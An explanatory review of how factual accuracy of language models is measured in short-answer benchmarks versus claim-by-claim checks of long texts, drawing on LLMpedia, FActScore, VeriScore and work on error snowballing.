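# Why short-question factuality scores can overstate how accurate language models are in long, open-ended text

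## How factual accuracy is scored in short answers and in long texts

Large language models correctly answer about 90% of the questions on some widely used tests of factual knowledge. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had a model of the same class write encyclopedia articles from memory. They could confirm only 68% of the claims they checked, even on subjects that have a Wikipedia page.

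A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, using numerical weights set by training on a very large body of text. This procedure favors likely text, which is not always true, so some of the resulting statements are false or have no evidence behind them. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. How often they occur is hard to say because it depends on what is counted. An older method counts correct answers to a fixed list of questions, while a newer one splits a long text into individual claims and checks each one.

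Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gap between short-answer and long-text scores. Fixed questions may leave out most of what models write about, an early error in a long text may lead to more errors, or a model may run out of facts it has learned well and continue with less certain ones. Much of the gap may also come from comparing percentages that are calculated differently. Evaluating these possibilities requires knowing how each percentage is calculated.

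### Questions with one right answer

A short-answer benchmark is a fixed set of factual questions, each with one correct answer, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. The 90% figure comes from the benchmark MMLU. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, assembled it from 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history, law and professional medicine. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for graduate admission tests and medical licensing exams. To test a model, a researcher gives it a question with four options, lettered A to D, and compares the probabilities it assigns to each letter as its next output. The most probable letter counts as the model's answer.

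With four options, blind guessing yields 25%. In 2020, the largest version of GPT-3, the strongest model that Hendrycks and colleagues could prompt in this way, scored 43.9%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the estimate for experts in each field was 89.8%. LLM Stats' *MMLU* leaderboard lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at 92.5%. The encyclopedia articles came from GPT-5-mini, a smaller model in the same family, and Saeed and Razniewski put the articles' score more than 21 percentage points below MMLU.

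Guessing raises a high MMLU score only slightly. Suppose a model can answer a share k of the questions and picks at random among the four options on the rest. Its expected score is then k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 90% corresponds to a k of about 87%. Two other features of the test seem more important. The model only has to pick the right answer from a list, whereas a model writing an article has to produce the fact unaided. Many of the questions also test more than factual recall. Some require a calculation, and others require applying a legal rule to an invented dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues intended the test to cover problem solving as well as knowledge of the world. An MMLU score is therefore a rather loose estimate of how many facts a model has right.

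SimpleQA is closer to a pure test of recall. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents this OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short questions without answer options, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. The question writers, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, had to ask questions with a single indisputable answer ("which city" rather than "where") that would not change with time. A second trainer then answered every question without seeing the first answer, and the question stayed in only if the two agreed. When a third trainer answered a sample of 1,000, the disagreements revealed real faults in about 3% of those questions.

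While writing a question for SimpleQA, the trainer also looked at four answers from OpenAI's own models and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. This rule makes SimpleQA hard, so a low score on it does not show how often a model errs on the questions people ordinarily ask. The GPT-5 family's scores on this test are quite different. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the models, gives an accuracy without web access of 55% for the large reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and 22% for its small version, gpt-5-thinking-mini. A model's short-answer score can evidently be above 90% or far below 50%, depending on who picked the questions and for what purpose.

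SimpleQA also differs from MMLU in how it treats unanswered questions. Another language model compares each answer with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so declining to answer does not count as an error. The score can then be the share of correct answers among all questions or among attempted questions only, and this choice can reverse a ranking. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. But Claude left 35% of the questions unattempted, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and among attempted questions Claude was right 44.5% of the time and GPT-4o 38%. Choosing the denominator is more difficult still for long texts.

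Wei and colleagues used only short questions because these are tractable. They described the link between short factual answers and long responses full of facts as an open research question, and did not claim that gains on short questions carry over to longer writing. OpenAI's public announcement, *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), repeats the caveat. A year earlier, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had warned in *FActScore* that short answers alone may give an inadequate picture, since in their data the later parts of a text were less accurate than the beginning.

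### Checking a long text claim by claim

In open-ended generation, the model chooses which claims to make, so there is no answer key. Grading the whole text as right or wrong makes little sense, since a biography may give the correct birthplace and an invented prize. Even a single sentence is often too long to grade this way. Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and about 40% of the sentences mixed information that was supported by the source they used with information that was not.

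The usual remedy has three steps. First, a language model splits the text into atomic claims. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, defines these as short statements containing a single piece of information, and notes that the checker then doesn't have to decide what "partly supported" means. In the instructions for its own checker, OpenAI splits two sentences about Barack Obama into six claims: that he is an American politician, is an attorney, was the 44th president, served from 2009 to 2017, belongs to the Democratic Party, and was the first African American president. Each claim has to name its subject, because a checker who sees only "he served from 2009 to 2017" can't verify it without knowing who "he" is.

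The second step is to find evidence, either in a fixed source such as Wikipedia or through a search engine. In the third step, a language model called the judge model reads the claim alongside the evidence and gives a verdict on whether the evidence supports it. In the most detailed set of verdicts in common use, a claim is *supported* if the evidence confirms it, *refuted* if the evidence contradicts it, and *unverifiable* if the evidence does not settle it. Not every method distinguishes all three, and much of the method's history consists of changes to the evidence, the list of claims and the verdicts.

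In 2023, FActScore set the pattern for scoring long texts. Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages and used the same prompt to ask three systems for a biography of each. Software split the biographies into short claims that each state one fact, and paid annotators corrected the list. Other annotators checked the claims against English Wikipedia and marked each relevant one as supported or not supported. The score is the share of all claims in a biography that are supported, averaged over the biographies that a system agreed to write. ChatGPT scored 58%, the older InstructGPT 42%, and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine, 71%.

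Doing this work by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. Their program retrieves passages from Wikipedia and has a language model use them to label each claim true or false. With the best variant for each system, the average automatic score came within two percentage points of the human average. The variant that came closest on ChatGPT's biographies was worse than another variant at judging single claims, but the false claims it labeled true and the true claims it labeled false roughly canceled out in the average.

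Later work has kept two decisions from this design. The score measures whether claims are supported by a source the reader has agreed to trust, rather than whether they are true. It also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong nationality.

Allowing only two verdicts had a larger effect on the scores. "Not supported" covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims that it doesn't address. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI and found that a Wikipedia sentence directly contradicted 13 of them. Another seven counted as errors only because the page as a whole omitted something it should have included if the claim were true, such as a film in an actor's list of credits. The rest were mostly subjective remarks and annotator mistakes.

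The automatic version checks each claim against a single page, so it can count a correct claim as unsupported, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. Their example is a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly names Taylor Hackford as the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. The claim counts as unsupported because Flaherty's page does not name the director, although the film's page does.

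SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced the single page with web search but kept the two verdicts. According to Zhao and colleagues, a language model first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, then discards claims that are irrelevant to the request. For each remaining claim, it writes search queries, five by default, and rates the claim against the results. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper that reviews earlier tests, reports that SAFE used GPT-3.5-turbo as the language model and Google for the searches. SAFE came with LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long answers on 38 topics, which extended the method beyond biographies. SAFE was also slow, and Zhao and colleagues needed more than 28 minutes and about 50 cents to check one response.

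In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) next revised which claims are extracted. They objected that FActScore and SAFE extract everything from a text, including material that nobody could check. For example, SAFE extracted the claims that 3.2 is a number and that somebody's grandfather had assembled a television. It also split one statement about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, the first being that the building is a place, so a single fact could count several times. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of one event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. This excludes advice, opinion and fiction. When three raters compared lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments.

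VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query and judges it against up to ten results. In a test of this step, human annotators judged 320 claims from model-written texts and found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive claims into one class, "unsupported", for all their later experiments. The final score therefore does not show that about fifteen in every sixteen "unsupported" claims in this sample were inconclusive.

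Later work has mostly reduced the computation the procedure needs or changed the model that judges the claims. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) calculated that VeriScore needs roughly 60 calls to a model or search engine for a 14-sentence response. They trained one small model to extract and judge all the claims in a single pass, again with two verdicts. For single responses, its scores have a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on training models to leave out doubtful claims, still uses VeriScore, now running on GPT-5. OpenAI uses its own check with three verdicts. Its o3 model lists the claims, then takes them in groups of ten, looks each one up on the web and marks it true, false or unsure.

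Automated graders sometimes disagree with human fact-checkers. Zhao and colleagues had three people with unrestricted internet access check 786 claims from biographies and took the majority opinion as correct. FActScore agreed with it on 70% of the claims and SAFE on 84%. Their own method, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and makes one web search for any claim Wikipedia does not support, agreed on 89%. They attribute FActScore's low agreement mainly to its narrow evidence, which leads it to mark supported claims as unsupported. If so, FActScore mostly makes models look less accurate than they are. Disagreement does not always mean that the grader is wrong, however. OpenAI found 75% agreement between people and the grader it runs on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. After inspecting the disagreements, it concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did.

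### Four ratios from the same verdicts

Saeed and Razniewski compute four ratios from the number of claims in a text (N) and the numbers that are supported (s), refuted (r) and unverifiable (u), where s + r + u = N. To illustrate these ratios, suppose an encyclopedia article contains 50 claims, of which a checker finds 35 supported, 1 refuted and 14 unverifiable.

| Ratio | Formula | In the invented article |
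|---|---|---|
| Precision | s / (s + r) | 35 / 36 = 97% |
| True rate | s / N | 35 / 50 = 70% |
| False rate | r / N | 1 / 50 = 2% |
| Unverifiable rate | u / N | 14 / 50 = 28% |

Precision excludes unverifiable claims and measures how often the text is right when the evidence gives a clear answer. The true rate includes them in the denominator. Its name is a little misleading, since a claim that the evidence doesn't settle may still be true. If the judge made no mistakes, the share of true claims in the article is between 70% (if all 14 unverifiable claims are false) and 98% (if all are true). Neither ratio narrows that range. The true rate also depends on the evidence available. With a less detailed source, some of the 35 supported claims would become unverifiable, and the true rate would fall even though the article stayed the same.

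A method with two verdicts merges the refuted claim and the 14 unverifiable ones into 15 "not supported" claims. It can still report 70%, but it cannot calculate the 97% because that requires the number of refuted claims. The literature also uses the word "precision" for both quantities. Min and colleagues, Song and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues and *Only Say What You Know* all use it for the supported claims divided by all the claims they checked, which the table calls the true rate. Two papers could therefore report the "factual precision" of the article above as 70% and 97% even if they agreed about every claim in it.

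The audit of GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia shows the same pattern at full scale, with 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% unverifiable on subjects that Wikipedia covers. Applying the precision formula to these figures gives 98.3%, but Saeed and Razniewski report 97.1% because they compute every ratio for each article separately and then average over articles, so an article with two settled claims counts as much as one with ten. They also check at most ten claims from each article rather than the whole text, and LLMpedia's *Factuality Evaluation* page accordingly lists 20,092 claims for 2,010 subjects. FActScore, by comparison, split entire biographies into claims, about 35 for each one that ChatGPT wrote.

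None of the four ratios accounts for what a text omits, so a model could get a perfect score with one safe sentence. VeriScore and several other methods therefore also measure recall, the share of the expected facts that an answer contains.

### Writing from memory and writing with search

A model can write from parametric memory alone, meaning what it can state from its trained weights without looking anything up, or it can use a search engine and base its text on the pages it finds. OpenAI ran its claim check both ways, using prompts from LongFact and FActScore. On FActScore's biographies, gpt-5-thinking-mini had an error rate of 3.7% without web access and 1.0% with it. On LongFact, search lowered the error rate from 0.9% to 0.6% for questions about concepts and from 1.8% to 0.8% for questions about particular objects.

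These low error rates are most comparable to the encyclopedia's false rate, which was also very low, so they are compatible with the finding that only 68% of claims in GPT-5-mini's articles were supported. An error rate alone also doesn't show how many claims the checker marked as unsure. The subjects differ too. FActScore's biographies cover people who have Wikipedia pages, while the encyclopedia covers whatever subjects the model's own articles link to.

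Search does not guarantee accuracy either. PerplexityAI used search in 2023, but Min and colleagues could confirm only 71% of its claims, even though every person in the test had a Wikipedia page it could have copied from. More importantly, search changes what the score measures. When a model draws on outside pages, a correct claim may come from its weights or from a page it has just read, and the finished text seldom shows which. Saeed and Razniewski therefore did not let the model that wrote the articles use search, and gave sources only to the judge.

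## The view that fixed question sets miss most of what models write

One explanation for the gap is that people who write test questions can only ask about what comes to mind. Saeed and Razniewski call this availability bias, a term that goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They argued in 1973 that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Someone compiling a test of world knowledge will tend to think of famous people, textbook topics and facts already listed in a database. A model that is reliable on those and weak elsewhere will score well on the test but still write poor articles about lesser-known subjects.

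Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, had already raised this objection to the usual way of measuring a model's knowledge, which is to sample facts from an existing source and count how many the model gets right. They found that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, could state many facts about art periods and people's hobbies, which existing databases did not cover, so a test that used only those databases would have missed them. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), on a later version of their work, adds that such tests can also miss a model's false beliefs. The bias can therefore make a model look worse or better than it is. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) write in *Beyond Questions* that a model may know a great deal that no question tests, and that a high score does not imply broad knowledge. Simon Razniewski of TU Dresden is a co-author of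 all these papers, so the case for this explanation comes mostly from one research group.

Fixed question sets can overstate a model's accuracy even if the model is no less accurate when it writes at length. Suppose a model is right about 95% of the facts it states on prominent subjects and 60% on obscure ones. If 90% of a test's questions were about prominent subjects, the model would score 91.5% (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60). If it wrote a collection of articles and only 20% were about prominent subjects, 67% of its claims would be right (0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60). The 24.5-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of subjects. If real models behave like this, their long texts on famous subjects should be nearly as accurate as their test scores suggest, and their texts on subjects no question writer would choose should be much less accurate.

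### Growing an encyclopedia from one article

To test this, researchers have to let the model choose the subjects. Hu and colleagues did this to build GPTKB, a database of three-part statements such as (Nelson Mandela, award, Nobel Peace Prize). They asked GPT-4o-mini for everything it knew about one subject, then for everything it knew about each named thing in its answer, and continued until they had 101 million statements about 2.9 million subjects. Saeed and Razniewski applied the same procedure to whole articles, since people mostly read a model's output as prose.

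Both projects begin with Vannevar Bush, the American engineer whose 1945 essay "As We May Think" anticipated linked documents. For LLMpedia, GPT-5-mini first proposes six or seven section headings, then writes the article with a target of 716 words, the average length on Wikipedia. It is also told to include 50 to 100 links to other subjects if the article's subject is famous, and 15 to 30 if it is not. Links may only go to subjects with proper names, such as people, organizations, places, events and works. The article on Bush links to Tufts University and to the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which he headed in the Second World War.

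Each link is a candidate for a new article, and three filters narrow the candidates. First, a program puts names into a standard form, so that "U.S." and "US" match, and drops those already on the list. GPT-5-mini then rejects generic terms such as "engineer" and keeps names that deserve their own entry. The last filter looks for different names for the same subject. It represents each subject as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. When two subjects' numbers are very close, the model reads about the first 30 words of each article and decides whether to merge them. This merges Deutschland with Germany but keeps Apple the company separate from the fruit. The model then writes articles on the remaining subjects, and the cycle repeats.

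The number of subjects grows quickly with each hop, or step along a link, from 58 at one hop from Bush to 2,344 at two and 40,923 at three. GPT-5-mini's articles contained 70.2 million links, which the filters reduced to about 1.06 million subjects. The model had written 1,008,947 articles when the run reached its computing limit at hop 6. About 96% of the subjects are four or more hops from Bush. Two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, wrote about 120,000 articles each from the same starting point. The project cost about $3,500 in OpenAI fees, not counting the computers that ran the other two models.

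The choice of Bush as the starting subject seems to matter little. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, ran small crawls of this kind on ancient Babylon with GPT-4.1-mini, using ten starting subjects that included kings, minor deities and the Akkadian language. On average the crawls ended with about 1,680 named subjects, nearly the same as when every run started from King Hammurabi. Changing the model or the language of the prompts had a larger effect. In Italian, German and French the crawl never finished, because the model kept producing slight variations on subjects it already had, such as "the government of Elam" and "the government of Elam during the Babylonian period".

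A crawl is also a biased sample of a model's knowledge. The instructions exclude general concepts, and asking for 50 to 100 links makes the model more likely to name things it would not otherwise have mentioned. Still, no one picked LLMpedia's million subjects, and most are unlikely to appear in any set of test questions.

### Checking the articles

Checking every claim in a million articles would be very expensive, so Saeed and Razniewski checked samples. A second OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracts up to ten atomic claims from each sampled article. A program then fetches evidence using only the subject's name, and GPT-4.1-nano judges the claims against that evidence. Searching for the claims themselves could turn up a page that repeats an invented detail. But searching only by name means a correct claim counts as unverifiable if the only page that confirms it is about something else, as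 with the film director whom FActScore could not find on an actor's page.

The first source is the subject's full Wikipedia article. For subjects without one, the program uses other websites, which it ranks by quality on a scale from 0 to 100. Saeed and Razniewski scored 133 sites by hand, including Britannica (100), the Library of Congress (97), *Nature* (95) and Reuters (94). Other sites with addresses ending in .edu, .gov or .org also qualify, with a default score of 70. The program reads up to three pages per subject and blocks Wikipedia and its sister sites to keep the second source independent of the first.

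Under its instructions, the judge must not mark a claim as refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. The instructions give the example of a claim that a school opened in 1920. If the evidence gives the year as 1850, the claim is refuted, but if the evidence says only that the school is in Paris, the claim is unverifiable. A program also changes "refuted" to "unverifiable" whenever the judge's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention". This changed 2.3% of the refuted verdicts.

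The results depend heavily on how strictly the judge treats claims for which it finds no evidence either way. The first version of the paper, which used a smaller collection of articles, gave a true rate of 74.7%, a false rate of 9.8% and an unverifiable rate of 15.5%, and Saeed and Razniewski's project page still shows the 74.7% figure. In the latest version, the corresponding rates are 68.4%, 1.2% and 30.5%. Part of the change could come from the different sample, but both versions also include results for the same 1,000 articles on subjects from Wikipedia's most heavily edited pages. On those articles, the false rate fell from 8.4% to 0.8%, while the unverifiable rate rose from 7.6% to 13.3%. Because the articles were the same, the difference must come from the check. Saeed and Razniewski argue that the strict rule is needed because a judge without it confuses missing evidence with contrary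 evidence. That seems right, but it also means that the low false rate is partly a result of the rule.

One person then reviewed the judge's verdicts on 99 claims with Wikipedia evidence, 33 for each verdict, and agreed with 29 of the supported verdicts, 27 of the refuted ones and 31 of the unverifiable ones. On 30 claims with evidence from other websites, the reviewer agreed with only seven of the ten refuted verdicts.

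Saeed and Razniewski argue that these errors largely cancel out, since the reviewer counted 37 supported claims in the first set and the judge counted 33, but they cancel only because the set has equal numbers of each verdict. In the encyclopedia itself, supported verdicts are more than fifty times as common as refuted ones, so claims wrongly marked as supported affect the result much more. Applying the reviewer's rates of disagreement to the random sample would lower the true rate from 68% to about 62%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only twelve disputed verdicts, but it suggests that the judge marked somewhat too many claims as supported.

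### Famous and obscure subjects

The 68.4% true rate applies to 567 articles whose subjects have a Wikipedia page, out of 1,000 chosen at random from GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia. Refuted claims explain very little of the gap between this rate and the MMLU score, since there were about 25 unverifiable claims for every refuted one.

The 1,000 articles on heavily edited Wikipedia subjects test availability bias more directly than the comparison with MMLU, because the model, writing procedure and check are the same and the main difference is who chose the subjects. GPT-5-mini had a true rate of 86.0% on these articles, against 68.4% on subjects from its own links. Choosing famous subjects raised the score by almost 18 points, to within a few points of the benchmark figure, as availability bias predicts. Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, had a true rate of 79.1% on the same 1,000 titles.

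The comparison does not separate two possible reasons for the increase. GPT-5-mini is probably more accurate on famous subjects because they appeared more often in its training data. But heavily edited Wikipedia pages also tend to be long and detailed, so they can confirm more of what the model writes. The articles on famous subjects were also longer, averaging about 2,000 words, although the check still took at most ten claims from each.

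In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski replace the crawl with subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia, excluding very short pages. They ask a model for all the facts it knows about each subject, so they control the subjects but not which facts the model states. They then check the statements against the Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents. In tests on 500 subjects, this evidence supported 67.1% of the statements by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 70.9% of those by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small GPT-5 Nano reached 82.7%, but it stated far fewer facts. They call this share precision, although it is calculated over all statements, like the true rate. The models, the evidence and the form of the answers all differ from LLMpedia's, so the similarity to 68.4% may be a coincidence. Still, it makes it less likely that LLMpedia's low score results only from following links.

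### Moving away from the starting article

LLMpedia's subjects generally become less familiar with each hop away from Vannevar Bush, so Saeed and Razniewski took additional samples at each hop. Their companion paper on the public website gives the following results. The rates in every column except the first apply only to subjects that have a Wikipedia page.

| Sample | Subjects with a Wikipedia page | True rate | False rate | Unverifiable rate | Precision |
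|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hop 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| Hop 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 98.7% |
| Hop 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 96.5% |
| Random sample | 56.7% | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 97.1% |

The true rate falls by 38 points between hop 1 and hop 6, almost entirely because more claims are unverifiable. The false rate never exceeds 2%. The hop 1 figures come from only ten articles with at most ten claims each, so a single claim can shift them by a percentage point. However, the decline does not depend on hop 1, since the true rate also falls by 24 points between hops 3 and 6.

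Hops are only a rough measure of how obscure a subject is. In GPTKB, Kyoto is three hops from Bush, while a minor colleague of his could be one hop away. Each hop can therefore mix well-known and little-known subjects, which should, if anything, make the differences between hops smaller than those between familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

Saeed and Razniewski attribute the decline to evidence becoming scarcer. Because the table includes only subjects with a Wikipedia page, their explanation has to be that the pages at hop 6 contain less of what GPT-5-mini writes. That is plausible for a small town or a minor official with a page of a few paragraphs, when the model has been told to write an article of average length with at least 15 links. The same decline would also appear if the model filled out such articles with invented details, since a short page would not mention those either.

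### Subjects that Wikipedia does not cover

The other 433 subjects in the random sample have no Wikipedia page. The search of other websites found usable evidence for 311 of them, and 57.6% of the claims about these subjects were rated true, 0.6% refuted and 41.8% unverifiable. None of the rates include the remaining 122 subjects, which are presumably the hardest to check. If all their claims counted as unconfirmed, the sources would support about 57% of the checked claims across the whole sample of 1,000 articles.

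Claims that can't be verified on Wikipedia can sometimes be checked against other websites. The companion paper's example is GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a subject at hop 4. Wikipedia confirmed four of the article's ten claims and left six unverifiable, but other websites confirmed five of those six. Using Wikipedia alone would give the article a true rate of 40%, although at least nine of its ten claims have support.

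A subject may also be missing from Wikipedia because it does not exist. Saeed and Razniewski warn that the crawl can produce imaginary subjects, and Hu and colleagues found series of made-up fictional characters in GPTKB, such as Officer K.I.T.T. XV and Officer K.I.T.T. XVI. Giordano and Razniewski invented 100 subjects for *Beyond Questions*, including a "Milan Flying Public Transport System", and asked newer models about them. GPT-5.4 made factual claims about 22 of the subjects and Llama 4 Scout did so for 91, even though both were instructed to return an empty list for anything they did not know.

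### Three models with different encyclopedias

Saeed and Razniewski compared the first 120,000 articles from each of the three models. Together these cover 280,494 subjects, but only 20,417 of them, or 7.3%, appear in all three collections. The researchers take this as evidence that models differ greatly in what they write about, which a fixed list of questions would miss.

The figure probably exaggerates the differences between the models, because even a single model's output varies from run to run. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski ran their Babylon crawl ten times with the same model and settings. On average, only 33% of the named subjects that appeared in either of two runs appeared in both. The equivalent figure for two different models in LLMpedia is 15% to 17%. The subject areas differ, but it seems much of the variation would occur even without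 changing the model. The limit of 120,000 articles also reduces the overlap. DeepSeek-V3 had accepted about 396,000 subjects when its run stopped and Llama about 498,000, so a subject missing from one encyclopedia may have still been in the queue.

The overlap also helps check whether a familiar subject makes a difference in other model families. Saeed and Razniewski took 1,000 of the shared subjects and 1,000 from each model's own collection, then compared the results for the subjects with a Wikipedia page.

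| Model | True rate on shared subjects | True rate in the model's own collection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 78.6% | 10.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 77.6% | 8.2 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.1% | 64.5% | 14.6 points |

Subjects that all three models reach are mostly well known, and 99% of them have a Wikipedia page, compared with roughly 81% in the separate collections. All three models did better on these shared subjects, and GPT-5-mini came first on both sets. Precision fell by at most 1.1 points between the two sets. Repeating the comparison would require settling which DeepSeek model was used, because LLMpedia's website labels it V3.2, while the main paper identifies it as the March 2025 release of V3.

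GPT-5-mini's true rate is 78.6% in this table, which covers its first 120,000 articles, and 68.4% in the main sample, which covers the full million. The later articles are farther from the starting point and cover less familiar subjects. A run of ten million articles would probably score lower still, so 68.4% describes this collection and is not a fixed property of the model. It also doesn't estimate how often GPT-5-mini is right when people use it, because the random sample weights every article equally and most readers will never look up most of these subjects. A benchmark with many famous subjects may be closer to what people ask about, even if it covers much less of what the model can write.

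Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the gap between benchmarks and open-ended writing is a gap in coverage, and that the main failure in long texts is "silence, not error". The results support the first conclusion fairly well. The true rate dropped on less familiar subjects in every comparison they made, and sources seldom contradicted the model. The second conclusion depends on what the unverifiable claims are. GPT-5-mini did make those claims, but the sources don't mention them, so they can't show whether the claims are obscure facts or inventions.

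## The view that one error leads to the next

Some of GPT-5-mini's unverifiable claims may be inventions, and one possible source of inventions is the model's own earlier text. A language model predicts each word from all the words before it, including those it wrote itself. If an article wrongly calls a chemist a physicist, the following sentences may add a physics degree and a physics prize. Researchers use the term snowballing for this effect, in which one error makes later errors more likely. A short-answer benchmark would miss it because the model answers each question separately, so a mistake on one cannot affect the next.

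### Independent errors and snowballing

A longer text is more likely to contain an error even without snowballing. Suppose each claim a model makes has a 98% chance of being right, independent of the others. The chance that a 60-claim text contains no error is then only 30% (0.98 to the power 60). But the sixtieth claim is as likely to be right as the first, and on average 98% of the claims are correct. FActScore and LLMpedia's check both report the share of claims that are supported, so errors of this kind don't lower the average score as the text gets longer.

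The table below gives three invented cases of a 60-claim text. In each case, a claim has a 2% chance of being wrong if it comes first or follows a correct claim.

| Chance of an error after a wrong claim | Chance of no errors in the text | Average share of wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 30% | 2% |
| 50% (snowballing with recovery) | 30% | 3.8% |
| 100% (no recovery) | 30% | 43% |

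All three cases have the same chance of producing a flawless text, because that chance depends only on whether a first error occurs. The share of wrong claims also depends on what happens after that error. In the second case, an error makes the next one 25 times as likely, but this adds less than two percentage points to the average error rate because few runs of errors begin and most end quickly. Snowballing can greatly reduce the accuracy of a long text only if first errors are common or the model rarely recovers from them.

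### The argument from exponential decay

The best-known argument about accumulating errors comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and, at the time, Meta. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) assumed that each token (the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step) has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that models of this kind are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix them. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) calculate in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that an error rate of 1% per token gives about an 86% chance of at least one error within 200 tokens.

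The algebra is correct, but it depends on assumptions that may not hold. Miranda (2026) lists them in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Miranda proposes testing the formula against a chain with two states, on track and off track, where text that has gone off track has some chance of returning at each step. The second row of the table above uses such a chain.

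Recovery from an error is most plausible when something checks the text. Miranda's example is a program that accepts or rejects each step of a mathematical proof. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a separate program could detect an error, go back and try again. Recovery is less plausible in an encyclopedia article written from memory, because nothing checks the claims until the article is finished.

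The formula also treats every token as equally risky. In the version that Bachmann and Nagarajan write down, a response is correct only if it matches a single right answer token for token. Many different articles about Vannevar Bush would be correct, however, and most changes of wording do no harm. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore divide a text's n tokens into k "key" tokens, such as those that state facts or draw logical connections, and the rest, which grammar and context make easy to predict. They estimate that key tokens make up about 5% to 10% of a text, and replace the formula with

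(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the others.

Dividing the tokens this way does not by itself make an error-free text more likely. A 1% error rate over 200 tokens means two expected errors. If both fall among 18 key tokens, the error rate on those tokens is 11% and the chance of an error-free text is 12%, about the same as the 13% from LeCun's formula. That chance falls more slowly with length only if k, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it does, but they did not measure k and the two error rates together. This may be true of an essay that depends on a few early decisions, but it seems less likely for an encyclopedia article, where almost every sentence adds new names and dates.

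### How earlier words could cause later errors

During training, a language model predicts each token from the preceding words of text that people wrote. When it generates text, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and many expected it to make generated text steadily worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* by having small models continue either genuine text or their own output. Starting from genuine text improved the results by at most about 2%, and the advantage did not clearly grow with the length of the opening. Even after an opening of shuffled words, the models soon returned to reasonable prose. But the tests measured the quality and variety of the wording, and a model can return to fluent English while still building on a false premise.

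Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) coined the term "hallucination snowballing" in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, asking whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before any reasoning. ChatGPT was right on about 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on 17%. After a wrong answer, the models gave false reasons for it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9,685.

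Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about each false reason in a new conversation. ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The 2024 conference version of *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* adds LLaMA2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, which recognized 94%. Lack of knowledge therefore can't explain most of these claims. The likelier cause is that the answer began with "Yes" or "No" and the rest had to fit.

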